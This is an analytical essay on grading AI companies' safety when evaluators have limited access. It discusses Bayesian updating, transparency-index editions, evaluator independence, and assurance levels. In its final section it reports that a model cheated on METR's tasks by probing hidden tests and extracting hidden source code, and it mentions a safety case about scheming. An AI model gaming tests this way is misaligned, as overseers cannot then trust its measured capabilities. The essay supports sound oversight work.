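Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that a company's safeguard is adequate. Of 100 such companies, 40 would have adequate safeguards and 60 would not. The evaluator interviews the head of safety, and the interview goes well. If 90% of companies with adequate safeguards and 60% of those without would give a good interview, 36 from each group would do so, and the probability rises to 50%. The evaluator then runs an independent test that 90% of adequate safeguards and 10% of inadequate ones would pass. The safeguard passes, and the probability rises to 90%.

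Nearly all of the increase comes from the test. Without the interview, a pass would have raised the probability from 40% to 86%. A bad interview is more informative than a good one. Only 10% of adequate companies would give a bad interview, compared with 40% of inadequate companies, so it would cut the probability from 40% to 14%.

More meetings don't necessarily help. Ten good interviews would raise the probability from 40% to about 97% if they were independent. But if all ten employees had read the same briefing note, the probability should rise only to close to 50%. An evaluator who hears the same reassuring answer for months may feel much surer without having learned anything new.

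An evaluator learns nothing from evidence that a company could produce whether its safeguard is good or poor. Suppose a company picks ten harmful requests and shows that its safeguard blocks all ten. A company with a poor safeguard could also find ten requests that its safeguard blocks, so the demonstration doesn't change the probability that the safeguard is good.

Selection is usually less extreme, as when a company releases only its favourable reports. An inadequate safeguard would pass the independent test at least once in 20 runs about 88% of the time. If the company ran the test 20 times and shows the evaluator one pass, that pass therefore raises the probability that the safeguard is adequate from 50% to only about 53%, not to the 90% that a pass on a single run would support. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a similar situation, in which a sender can run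 extra experiments in private and reveal only some of the results.

A few bad results among the good ones don't prove that a company is being open. In the model from *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), a sender does about as well as possible by claiming to be somewhat better than it is and disclosing a large body of data that looks the way honest data would if the claim were true. Readers are better protected when a bad company would be very unlikely to get certain results.

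The percentages in these examples are invented, and real evaluators would struggle to agree on theirs. Two members of a six-person outside team tried a related method on Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the method made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that they did not find its outputs directly useful. An evaluator probably gains most from asking how often a bad company would have produced the same evidence, even without putting a number on the answer.

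### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has graded AI companies three times, using a different mix of evidence each time. It scores what a company discloses about its main foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4, on 100 indicators worth one point each.

| Edition | Companies | Evidence | Indicators | Average score |
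|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers found | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies wrote | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 reports by companies, 6 by the researchers | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged | 41 |

For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to report on every indicator, then discussed the scores with them by email and video call. The average company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which accounted for 14.2 points, or about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The rest could have come from public documents that the 2023 search had missed, from newer models, or from the different set of companies.

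AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had the biggest rise, from 25 to 75. The researchers scored the same model, Jurassic-2, on the same indicators in both editions. Among other things, the company disclosed the carbon emissions from the model's training, even though that training had finished before the first edition came out. The rise reflected a real improvement in transparency, but a grader interested in how AI21 builds its models would have learned mostly about things the company had already done.

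OpenAI's score rose by one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had taken down a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that OpenAI couldn't detect text written by GPT-4. This disclosure fairly earned a point for transparency. On a scorecard of safeguards, the same admission would earn 0, lowering OpenAI's highest possible score but leaving its lowest unchanged.

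The researchers also learned from the companies why some answers were missing. Some companies had the information but withheld it, citing legal exposure or trade secrets. Others had never collected it, or couldn't easily get lawyers, engineers and executives to approve its release. A grader of safety practices could use these explanations to decide how suspicious to be of each gap, even when the score stays the same.

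### Why the 2025 fall is not like for like

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score had fallen by 17 points. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) notes that the criteria had changed, but not in its headline.

About half of the fall comes from four companies that the index hadn't scored before, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5. About 3 more points come from the departure of five developers, including the top scorer of 2024. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only about 6 points, from 55 to 49.

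The evidence about two of those nine had also changed. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled reports for them. The other seven wrote their own in both years, and their average fell from about 56 to 54. Five of the seven scored lower. Some scores changed much more than the average, with IBM rising from 64 to 95 and Meta falling from 60 to 31.

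Companies seem to score much higher when they write their own reports. In 2025 those that did averaged 54, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Part of the gap is probably due to secretive companies being less willing to write reports. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators based on things anyone can see, such as published weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller than the overall one, which suggests that the lack of a company-written report also lowered scores, though the comparison rests on only six indicators.

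This problem is likely to grow if companies keep becoming less willing to write reports. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write one fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

Only nine indicators stayed the same. Many of the revised ones are stricter. The old index gave a point for a general description of several things a model can do, while the new one requires a list of the abilities that the developer specifically trained for. A few changes made points easier to get. For example, a company can get credit for saying it lacks a figure and naming the supplier who has it.

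Under the new rules, a company can lose points for careful wording. Google described several ways it acquires training data but introduced them with "for example". Stanford CRFM gave it 0, partly because readers couldn't tell whether the list was complete. Google might have earned the point without changing its data, by following the index's categories and confirming that it had left nothing out.

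While the researchers were finishing the edition, companies saw their initial scores and clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators each. The average score rose by 9.7 points within a few months, which is too short a time for the companies themselves to have changed that much. Without this exchange, the edition would have reported an average of about 31 and an even steeper decline.

Some of the decline was real, though, and the changes at individual companies are better evidence of growing secrecy than the 17-point fall. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much data it had trained its model on, and OpenAI named the company whose computers it used. In 2025 neither disclosed the same fact about its newer model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral's flagship went from a model with public weights to one with private weights, which would lower its score on any sensible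 version of the index.

Disclosure about model-weight security may instead have grown. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights, and credited the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The descriptions don't show whether the defences would prevent theft.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators. Without changes, they would soon have covered outdated technology. The researchers could have kept the years comparable by also scoring the 2025 reports on the old indicators, but that would have roughly doubled the scoring work. Rescoring just a few companies would have taken much less work and given readers a rough idea of how much harder the new index was.

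### When a grade should fall

A company may withdraw access after an evaluator has already seen some of its evidence. Suppose the company with the 54 to 74 range stops sharing the two items that scored 60. The evidence the evaluator saw is still accurate at that point, but it becomes less reliable over time. If each item's score could move by up to 20 points a year, the range would widen to 50–78 after one year and 46–82 after two, and it would be back to 42–82 after three. The 20-point figure is arbitrary, and a grader should choose a larger one for practices that change quickly.

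The withdrawal may itself be evidence. Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that a company's safeguard is adequate, and that in a typical year 10% of companies with adequate safeguards and 30% of those with inadequate ones end an evaluator's access. If this company ends access, the evaluator's confidence should drop to 75%. The drop should be larger if the company acted a day after the evaluator asked for the incident log, and much smaller if it closed access to every evaluator after a security breach.

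Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite the international auditing standard as a precedent. But that standard doesn't let an auditor reject the accounts because of a refusal alone. An AI grader should likewise publish the refusal and treat it as a reason for doubt, but not record it as a failed test.

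A new model can also make part of a grade obsolete. If two of the company's six visible criteria are tests of the model, replacing the model turns both into gaps. The original range of 42 to 82 then widens to 28 to 88, though nobody has found anything wrong. An evaluator could reasonably keep the old results on a public scorecard for a few weeks, clearly marked as results for the previous model, but they aren't enough for deciding whether to release the new one.

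Under Google DeepMind's published approach, if a model stays below an early-warning threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled test will also stay below the danger level. The outside reviewers of its safety case objected that the company is trying to increase some of the relevant abilities because they make a model more useful. They wanted the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model may need a new grade if many more people can use it or if it is connected to more important systems, just as a new model may need one.

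An incident should lower a grade in proportion to how surprising it is. Suppose that 5% of adequate safeguards and 50% of inadequate ones suffer a certain kind of breach in any year. An evaluator who was 90% confident that a safeguard was adequate should be about 47% confident after such a breach. The breach doesn't prove that the safeguard was inadequate, since adequate ones sometimes fail.

An incident is worse if it shows that the company's earlier assurances were false. Suppose three of the six visible scores rested on written statements from the company, and the incident disproves one of them. That criterion's score drops to 0. The evaluator can no longer rely on the other two statements without checking them, so those criteria become gaps. The range goes from 42–82 to 21–81. The company could still be good in most respects, but the evaluator knows much less than before.

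A company that finds and reports its own mistake deserves milder treatment. Anthropic corrected its statement about training pressure on its model's reasoning after METR asked for details. The correction was a reason to check Anthropic's other statements about training, but treating it as harshly as a falsehood exposed by an outsider would discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes.

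Finally, a grade can fall because someone finds a flaw in the argument behind it. Google DeepMind's safety case relied on the assumption that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The outside reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. The damage occurred without anyone hiding anything, which is a good reason to lower confidence in the assumption. But the outage was an accident, so it doesn't show how easily someone could do such damage on purpose without being caught. Because the outage happened before the safety case appeared, a grader who had relied on the assumption should correct the old grade as well as the new one.

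### Rules for expiry and review

Brundage and colleagues argue that an assessment should remain valid only while its assumptions hold, and that each certificate should list the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters once or twice a year, reviewing others after particular events, and monitoring the fastest-changing ones automatically. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for documenting AI tests in which evaluators name in advance the events that would make them reconsider the test itself. The table combines these ideas into a possible schedule.

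| Part of the grade | Normal expiry | Earlier review if |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security | 12 months | The company rewrites a key policy, loses a key leader or ends access |
| Tests of a model | When the company replaces the model | The model gets new tools, training or permissions |
| Safeguards in use | 6 months, with automatic monitoring in between | An outsider breaks one, or monitoring detects a change |
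| The test itself | When nearly every model passes | The questions leak into training data |

The evaluator also has to decide which changes are big enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this yet, and warn auditors against overreacting. Companies may adjust their models every week, and readers would soon ignore a grade that was always under review.

An evaluator can decide whether to act immediately or wait by asking if a change could alter a decision that someone makes with the grade. Suppose a customer requires at least 40 points and the company's range is 54 to 74. Even if the two newly disclosed items stopped counting, the bottom of the range would be 42 and the company would still pass, so the evaluator can wait for the next scheduled review. If the customer requires 50 points, the company could fail after the same loss, and the evaluator should suspend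 the grade at once.

An evaluator should suspend a grade before making any downgrade final. The evaluator marks the grade as under review, states the reason, and gives the company a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to supply new evidence. If the company supplies none, the evaluator publishes the wider range that the remaining evidence supports. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flattering old grade by answering slowly.

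The evaluator should label every grade change with its cause: the company changed, the evidence changed, the criteria changed, or the evaluator corrected a mistake. If several causes apply, the evaluator should state how many points each one accounts for. Old grades should stay on the website with their dates and the reasons they were replaced, so that readers can see whether a company improves between reviews or only shares more evidence shortly before them.

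Grades on a scorecard also need an expiry date in case its author stops updating it, because an old letter grade, like those on AI Lab Watch, looks the same as a new one. A website could easily replace each grade with "expired" after 12 months unless someone renews it.

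## Whether dependence on the rated company makes grades lenient

A company that can end an evaluator's access has some influence over the grade it receives, even if it never asks for a better one. Evaluators may need a company's money or its permission to keep examining its models, and those who work inside the company may want to stay on good terms with their coworkers. Each of these three forms of dependence can raise a grade without anyone lying.

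Suppose an evaluator paid by the company it rates scores ten criteria, and on each could honestly defend any score within 5 points of a middle value. If it resolves every doubt in the company's favour, the overall grade will be 5 points higher than if it had given the middle scores. A paying company can also raise its grade through its choice of evaluator. Suppose five honest evaluators would give the same company grades that vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the company can predict which one will be most lenient and hires that one, its grade will on average be about 6 points above the average of all five, even though no evaluator has changed how it grades.

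An evaluator who needs access may avoid asking for an incident log, agree to a test that is too short, or cut criticism that isn't essential, and everything in the report may still be true.

The effect of personal ties is harder to detect. An evaluator who spends months inside a company hears its reasons for each decision far more often than the objections, and may begin to find things reasonable that an outsider would question. They may also hope for a job there. But they have learned a lot about the company too, so a higher grade after six months could be lenient or just better informed.

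### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on dependence comes from factory audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

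The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.

- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.

- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.

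- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new system's incentives, so incompetence can't explain most of the false reports.

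Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them.

Because all the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with repeat checks. If auditors got a higher fee but weren't checked, plants could still make side payments to them.

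### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Credit ratings better isolate the effect of who pays. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, then rose to match Moody's once borrowers paid.

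Jiang and colleagues estimate that ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The average increase saved the borrower about $51,000 a year in interest. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had become more generous for some unrelated reason, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

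This is strong evidence that the payer affected the grade, but it doesn't show which grades were right, because S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. Investors aren't neutral either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher interest. Some investors want those bonds but face rules that make poorly rated ones costly to hold, so a generous rating helps them.

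The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends letting borrowers pay for ratings, arguing that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even in the markets at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, securities with lower ratings defaulted more often. However, this shows only that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order, and the order would be the same if every grade were 10 points higher.

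*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated companies more favourably, relative to S&P, if Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments in them. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms with a longer relationship with an agency had better ratings than similar firms but didn't default less often. If the agencies had learned good news about these firms over the years, the firms should have defaulted less. Mählmann thinks it more likely that firms learn to game the process or that agencies have an incentive to please them. These findings are only correlations, but they are the closest available to evidence on long-term access.

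### What applies to a field with few companies

The 29% figure can't be used to estimate how often AI evaluators are too lenient, because they work under different conditions. In Gujarat, dozens of audit firms competed on price for hundreds of plants. Few outsiders read their reports, and a plant could change auditors without attracting attention. METR and its peers publish under their own names, and most of their readers would be glad to find a mistake. An AI company that dropped METR would also make the news.

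But each company matters more to an evaluator that has few to evaluate. A Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year, so losing one reduced a busy team's work by about 7%. An evaluator that studies four leading AI companies loses a quarter of the companies it studies if it falls out with one.

The finding that the same firm reports differently under different incentives probably applies to AI evaluators, because it doesn't depend on the number of firms. So does the finding that leniency appears where the rated party has most to gain, which for an AI company might be just before it releases a major model. An improvement like the fall in pollution is less likely. Plants cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down, and more honest grading of AI systems may change little if nobody penalises a bad grade.

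### Accenture, METR and Redwood

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

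Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. A joint announcement nine months earlier described a new Accenture group built around Anthropic's Claude models, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and joint products for banks, hospitals and governments (Anthropic, 2025). A damaging safety report about Claude would make those products harder to sell, so Accenture has a reason to hope that Claude is safe, whatever Anthropic pays it for the evaluation. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention this conflict.

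Accenture is so large that it would probably survive losing Anthropic as a client, and missing a serious danger would hurt its reputation. But the staff who do the evaluation may depend on the contract much more than the parent company does. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises a similar concern about firms that run private tests of AI models and also do business with leading developers.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". As AFP quotes it, the letter says that evaluators should, at a minimum, not belong to or answer to frontier AI companies, have no other significant commercial business with them, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts the second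 condition with Accenture's joint business group, and Accenture seems unable to meet that condition. An evaluator paid a flat fee by the rated company would meet all three conditions, as would one that takes no money but can't do its work without access from the company.

Anthropic's own criteria are stricter in one respect. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company wants evaluators who own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. But almost all evaluators of unreleased models depend operationally on the developer.

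METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from their employees. Its money comes from foundations, other donors and the AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. But it uses the companies' models for free on a significant scale. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said that this and its work on non-public models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

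A commenter on the Frontier Risk Report, METR's joint assessment of four companies, says METR admits in a footnote that it avoided some unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR stands by the report's conclusions. If the commenter's reading is right, the report could be somewhat too lenient even if every sentence in it is accurate.

SecureBio's experience with OpenAI shows how little bargaining power an evaluator can have. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it then got four. Several evaluators have adopted a standard stating that independent evaluations often need at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio disclosed the short deadline, as an evaluator in its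 position should, but it didn't refuse the work.

After a reader compared AI evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that kept quiet about fraud at its large client Enron, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed that the tension was concerning. But he said that Redwood isn't very dependent on official relationships with AI developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Shlegeris is judging his own organisation, but it is worth asking of any evaluator whether it could survive losing these relationships, because one with other research to fall back on can walk away from bad terms.

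Approval from an evaluator that depends on the rated company should reassure readers less than approval from an independent one, but its criticism deserves slightly more weight. For example, an independent evaluator might reject 10% of adequate safeguards and 80% of inadequate ones, while a dependent one rejects only 5% and 60%. A reader who initially thinks a safeguard is 50% likely to be adequate should lower that to 11% after a rejection by the independent evaluator, or to 8% after a rejection by the dependent one.

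### Colleagues, former employers and future buyers

AI evaluation is a small field in which people often know each other. MINT Lab notes, for example, that Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he started the auditing nonprofit AVERI. Evaluators with that kind of background can be too sympathetic or too hostile to a former employer, but they also learn from it where to look.

METR's six researchers embedded at Anthropic work apart from the rest of METR. According to Clubic, even METR staff who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded researchers' work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means most of the people the six can discuss their findings with are Anthropic employees. In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs contrasts the six with the larger teams and rotating staff that examine big banks.

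Evaluators can also have a personal or financial interest in a company's future plans. Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests independence, but a start-up's owners will remember that the company they are assessing might make another offer.

A company can make access less useful without formally ending it. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now say less to evaluators, and evaluators who want candid conversations have another reason to avoid upsetting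 the company.

### Why companies want to choose

AI companies have real reasons for wanting to choose their evaluators. The work requires rare skills, and an incompetent evaluator could publish a false alarm or miss a danger. The companies also fear leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic cited the urgency of the task to justify paying Accenture directly.

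These are good reasons to let a company reject an unsuitable evaluator, but much weaker reasons to let it pick the one it likes best. The proposed ban on working for two companies at once would reduce leaks, but it would make each embedded evaluator depend on a single company. If companies insist on the ban, evaluators should at least have guaranteed work for some time after the assignment ends.

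### Remedies

Pooled funding is the most widely supported remedy. Anthropic says that money for evaluations should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pay into a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start, so that an evaluator could criticise one company without losing its income. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, and if it controlled the fund, it might still avoid funding evaluators whom the whole industry finds too harsh. An independent board should decide who gets the money. The fund should also pay evaluators before the results are known, as New York's attorney general required of credit rating customers in a 2008 agreement with the rating agencies.

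Pooled funding does little to reduce leniency if each company still chooses its evaluator. Random assignment would be hard in a field where only a few organisations can test a model's knowledge of virology, but it can work with a short list. In the example with five evaluators, the company gained about 6 points by picking the most lenient. If it could only exclude the harshest and a lottery chose among the other four, it would gain about 1.5 points on average. A company with a genuine security objection to one evaluator could still exclude that one instead.

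An assigned evaluator also needs a legal right to enter, or the company can refuse. Existing rules don't guarantee this. The EU's code of practice provides only for "appropriate" access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that it leaves the term vague. From 2028 an Illinois law will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, but a company that has to commission an audit can still choose the auditor. Gujarat had compulsory audits for more than a decade before the experiment, and many of the reports were false, although a plant that failed to submit one could lose its water and electricity.

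Repeat checks are probably the easiest remedy to start with, because they need only two evaluators and a willing company. Suppose an evaluator reviews 25 of a company's claims and wrongly accepts five. A second evaluator who rechecks five of the 25 at random has a 71% chance of picking at least one of the mistakes. Someone other than the company should choose both the second evaluator and the claims, and the company has to keep the same version of the model available. Rerunning a hacking test is much like taking another pollution reading, but a judgement that monitoring is adequate is harder to recheck because two careful people may disagree. Paying evaluators for agreement, as the experiment did in its second year, would be risky for such judgements because evaluators might report what they expect the other to say.

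Cooling-off periods deal with personal ties. An evaluator could agree not to take a job at a company for a year after assessing it, and a former employee could wait a year before assessing it. The second rule has a bigger downside, because former employees are some of the few people who know how these companies work. It might be enough to bar them from leading the assessment or grading their old team.

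Rotating evaluators would limit long relationships. Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, but this didn't prevent the false reports because the plant could also choose the next auditor.

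## How to state and report a grade made under limited access

A report needs separate marks for the grade and for the evaluator's confidence in it. An evaluator can be almost certain that a company's security is poor, or have only a weak reason to think it is good. A conservative grade mixes the two because it falls whenever there is little evidence.

A grade range shows how much evidence is missing, and an assurance level shows how far readers should trust the rest of the evidence. Two companies could have the same range of 54 to 74 out of 100 but different assurance levels, because the evaluator ran tests and read original records at one company and accepted the other's written answers.

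### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors give two levels of assurance. For a company's yearly accounts, they normally give reasonable assurance, which means they gather enough evidence to make an undetected serious mistake unlikely, then state their opinion that the accounts are fair. For half-year accounts, they often give limited assurance, which takes less work, mostly questioning management and comparing figures. They then report only that they noticed nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong.

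Readers should look hardest at the assurance level when the grade is high, because a clean report is stronger evidence after a more thorough examination. Suppose half of all safeguards are adequate, and an evaluator never wrongly criticises an adequate one. If a limited examination catches half of the inadequate safeguards, a clean report raises the probability that a safeguard is adequate from 50% to 67%. If a more thorough examination catches 90% of them, a clean report raises it to 91%. If either examination finds a serious flaw, the safeguard is inadequate and the assurance level hardly matters.

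Auditors also use these levels outside finance. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends applying ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining things other than financial accounts, to AI systems. BABL AI is an audit firm, so it would benefit if others agreed. The standard's useful list of roles includes the party responsible for what is being examined, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work and the practitioner who examines it. An AI company often builds the model, runs the tests and hires the evaluator, and a report should make that clear.

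### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of AI companies, called AI Assurance Levels or AALs.

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Scope | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of a model, some non-public information; usually a few weeks | Heavy | One system and the decisions about it | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
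| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal safety documents, sample logs, past incidents, staff interviews; at least months | Some, but conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any decision; several years | Little | Presumptively everything the company does | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
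| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | None that would matter if the company lied | Everything, including attempts to deceive the auditor | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts at evasion |

An auditor at AAL-1 can find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, but may miss a gap between a written procedure and what staff do. An auditor at AAL-2 can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying. Only auditors at the top two levels aim to detect deliberate deception.

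Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 was not yet feasible. They thought that with heavy investment, the methods for AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and those for AAL-4 in late 2027. AAL-1 was already achievable, and they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000–600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4.

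The practical consequence is that an evaluator who claims today to have ruled out deception by a company is almost certainly claiming too much.

The AAL names are easy to confuse with AL1 to AL3, the access levels for testing a model, but deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. For example, METR's team inside Anthropic has deeper access than AAL-1 requires, but the assurance level of its findings will depend on what it checks. One report may contain findings of very different quality, such as a hacking test that the evaluator ran and a security claim that the company made in a letter. Giving each important finding its own assurance level is better than giving the whole report the level of its best finding.

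### When readers mistake the level for a grade

A reader who sees "AAL-3" on a company's website may well mistake it for a safety grade of three out of four, because a higher number is better on many similar scales. Google DeepMind's claim to have reached security level 2, for example, was about the strength of its defences. A company could exploit this confusion by advertising the level of an audit without its verdict.

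Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. But their examples are mostly favourable, partly because they expect companies to fix problems before the results come out. If most published audits follow this pattern, readers will learn to associate a high assurance level with a safe company.

This is a good reason never to print the assurance level alone, but evaluators should still report it. Without it, readers would have to guess how much the evaluator saw, and investors reading unsolicited credit ratings tended to overestimate this. Evaluators can avoid most of the confusion by writing the level in words next to the verdict, as in "poor security, high assurance". Their contracts can also forbid the company to quote one without the other.

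A high assurance level may still be a weak sign of safety, because companies with good practices have less to lose by giving evaluators access. An evaluator can allow for this when estimating the score of an item the company refused to show. Raising the grade again because the assurance level is high would count the same evidence twice.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single number can leave out. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The figure doesn't measure how long a model can keep running, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day,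 according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of METR's tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating.

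| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR considers reliable |

An attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so evaluators can treat it like other missing evidence. Counting every such attempt as a failure gives the lowest possible score, and counting every one as a success gives the highest. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. That assumption is especially weak in METR's case, because discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

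A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would think GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Adding the interval of 5 to 40 hours wouldn't help much, because it doesn't include uncertainty about which scoring rule to use. The usual rule also gives a lower score to a model that cheats more, so in a test for dangerous capabilities, cheating can make a model look less capable and therefore safer.

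METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A fair one-line summary would be "below the threshold, limited assurance", with the range of 11.3 to over 270 hours beside it.

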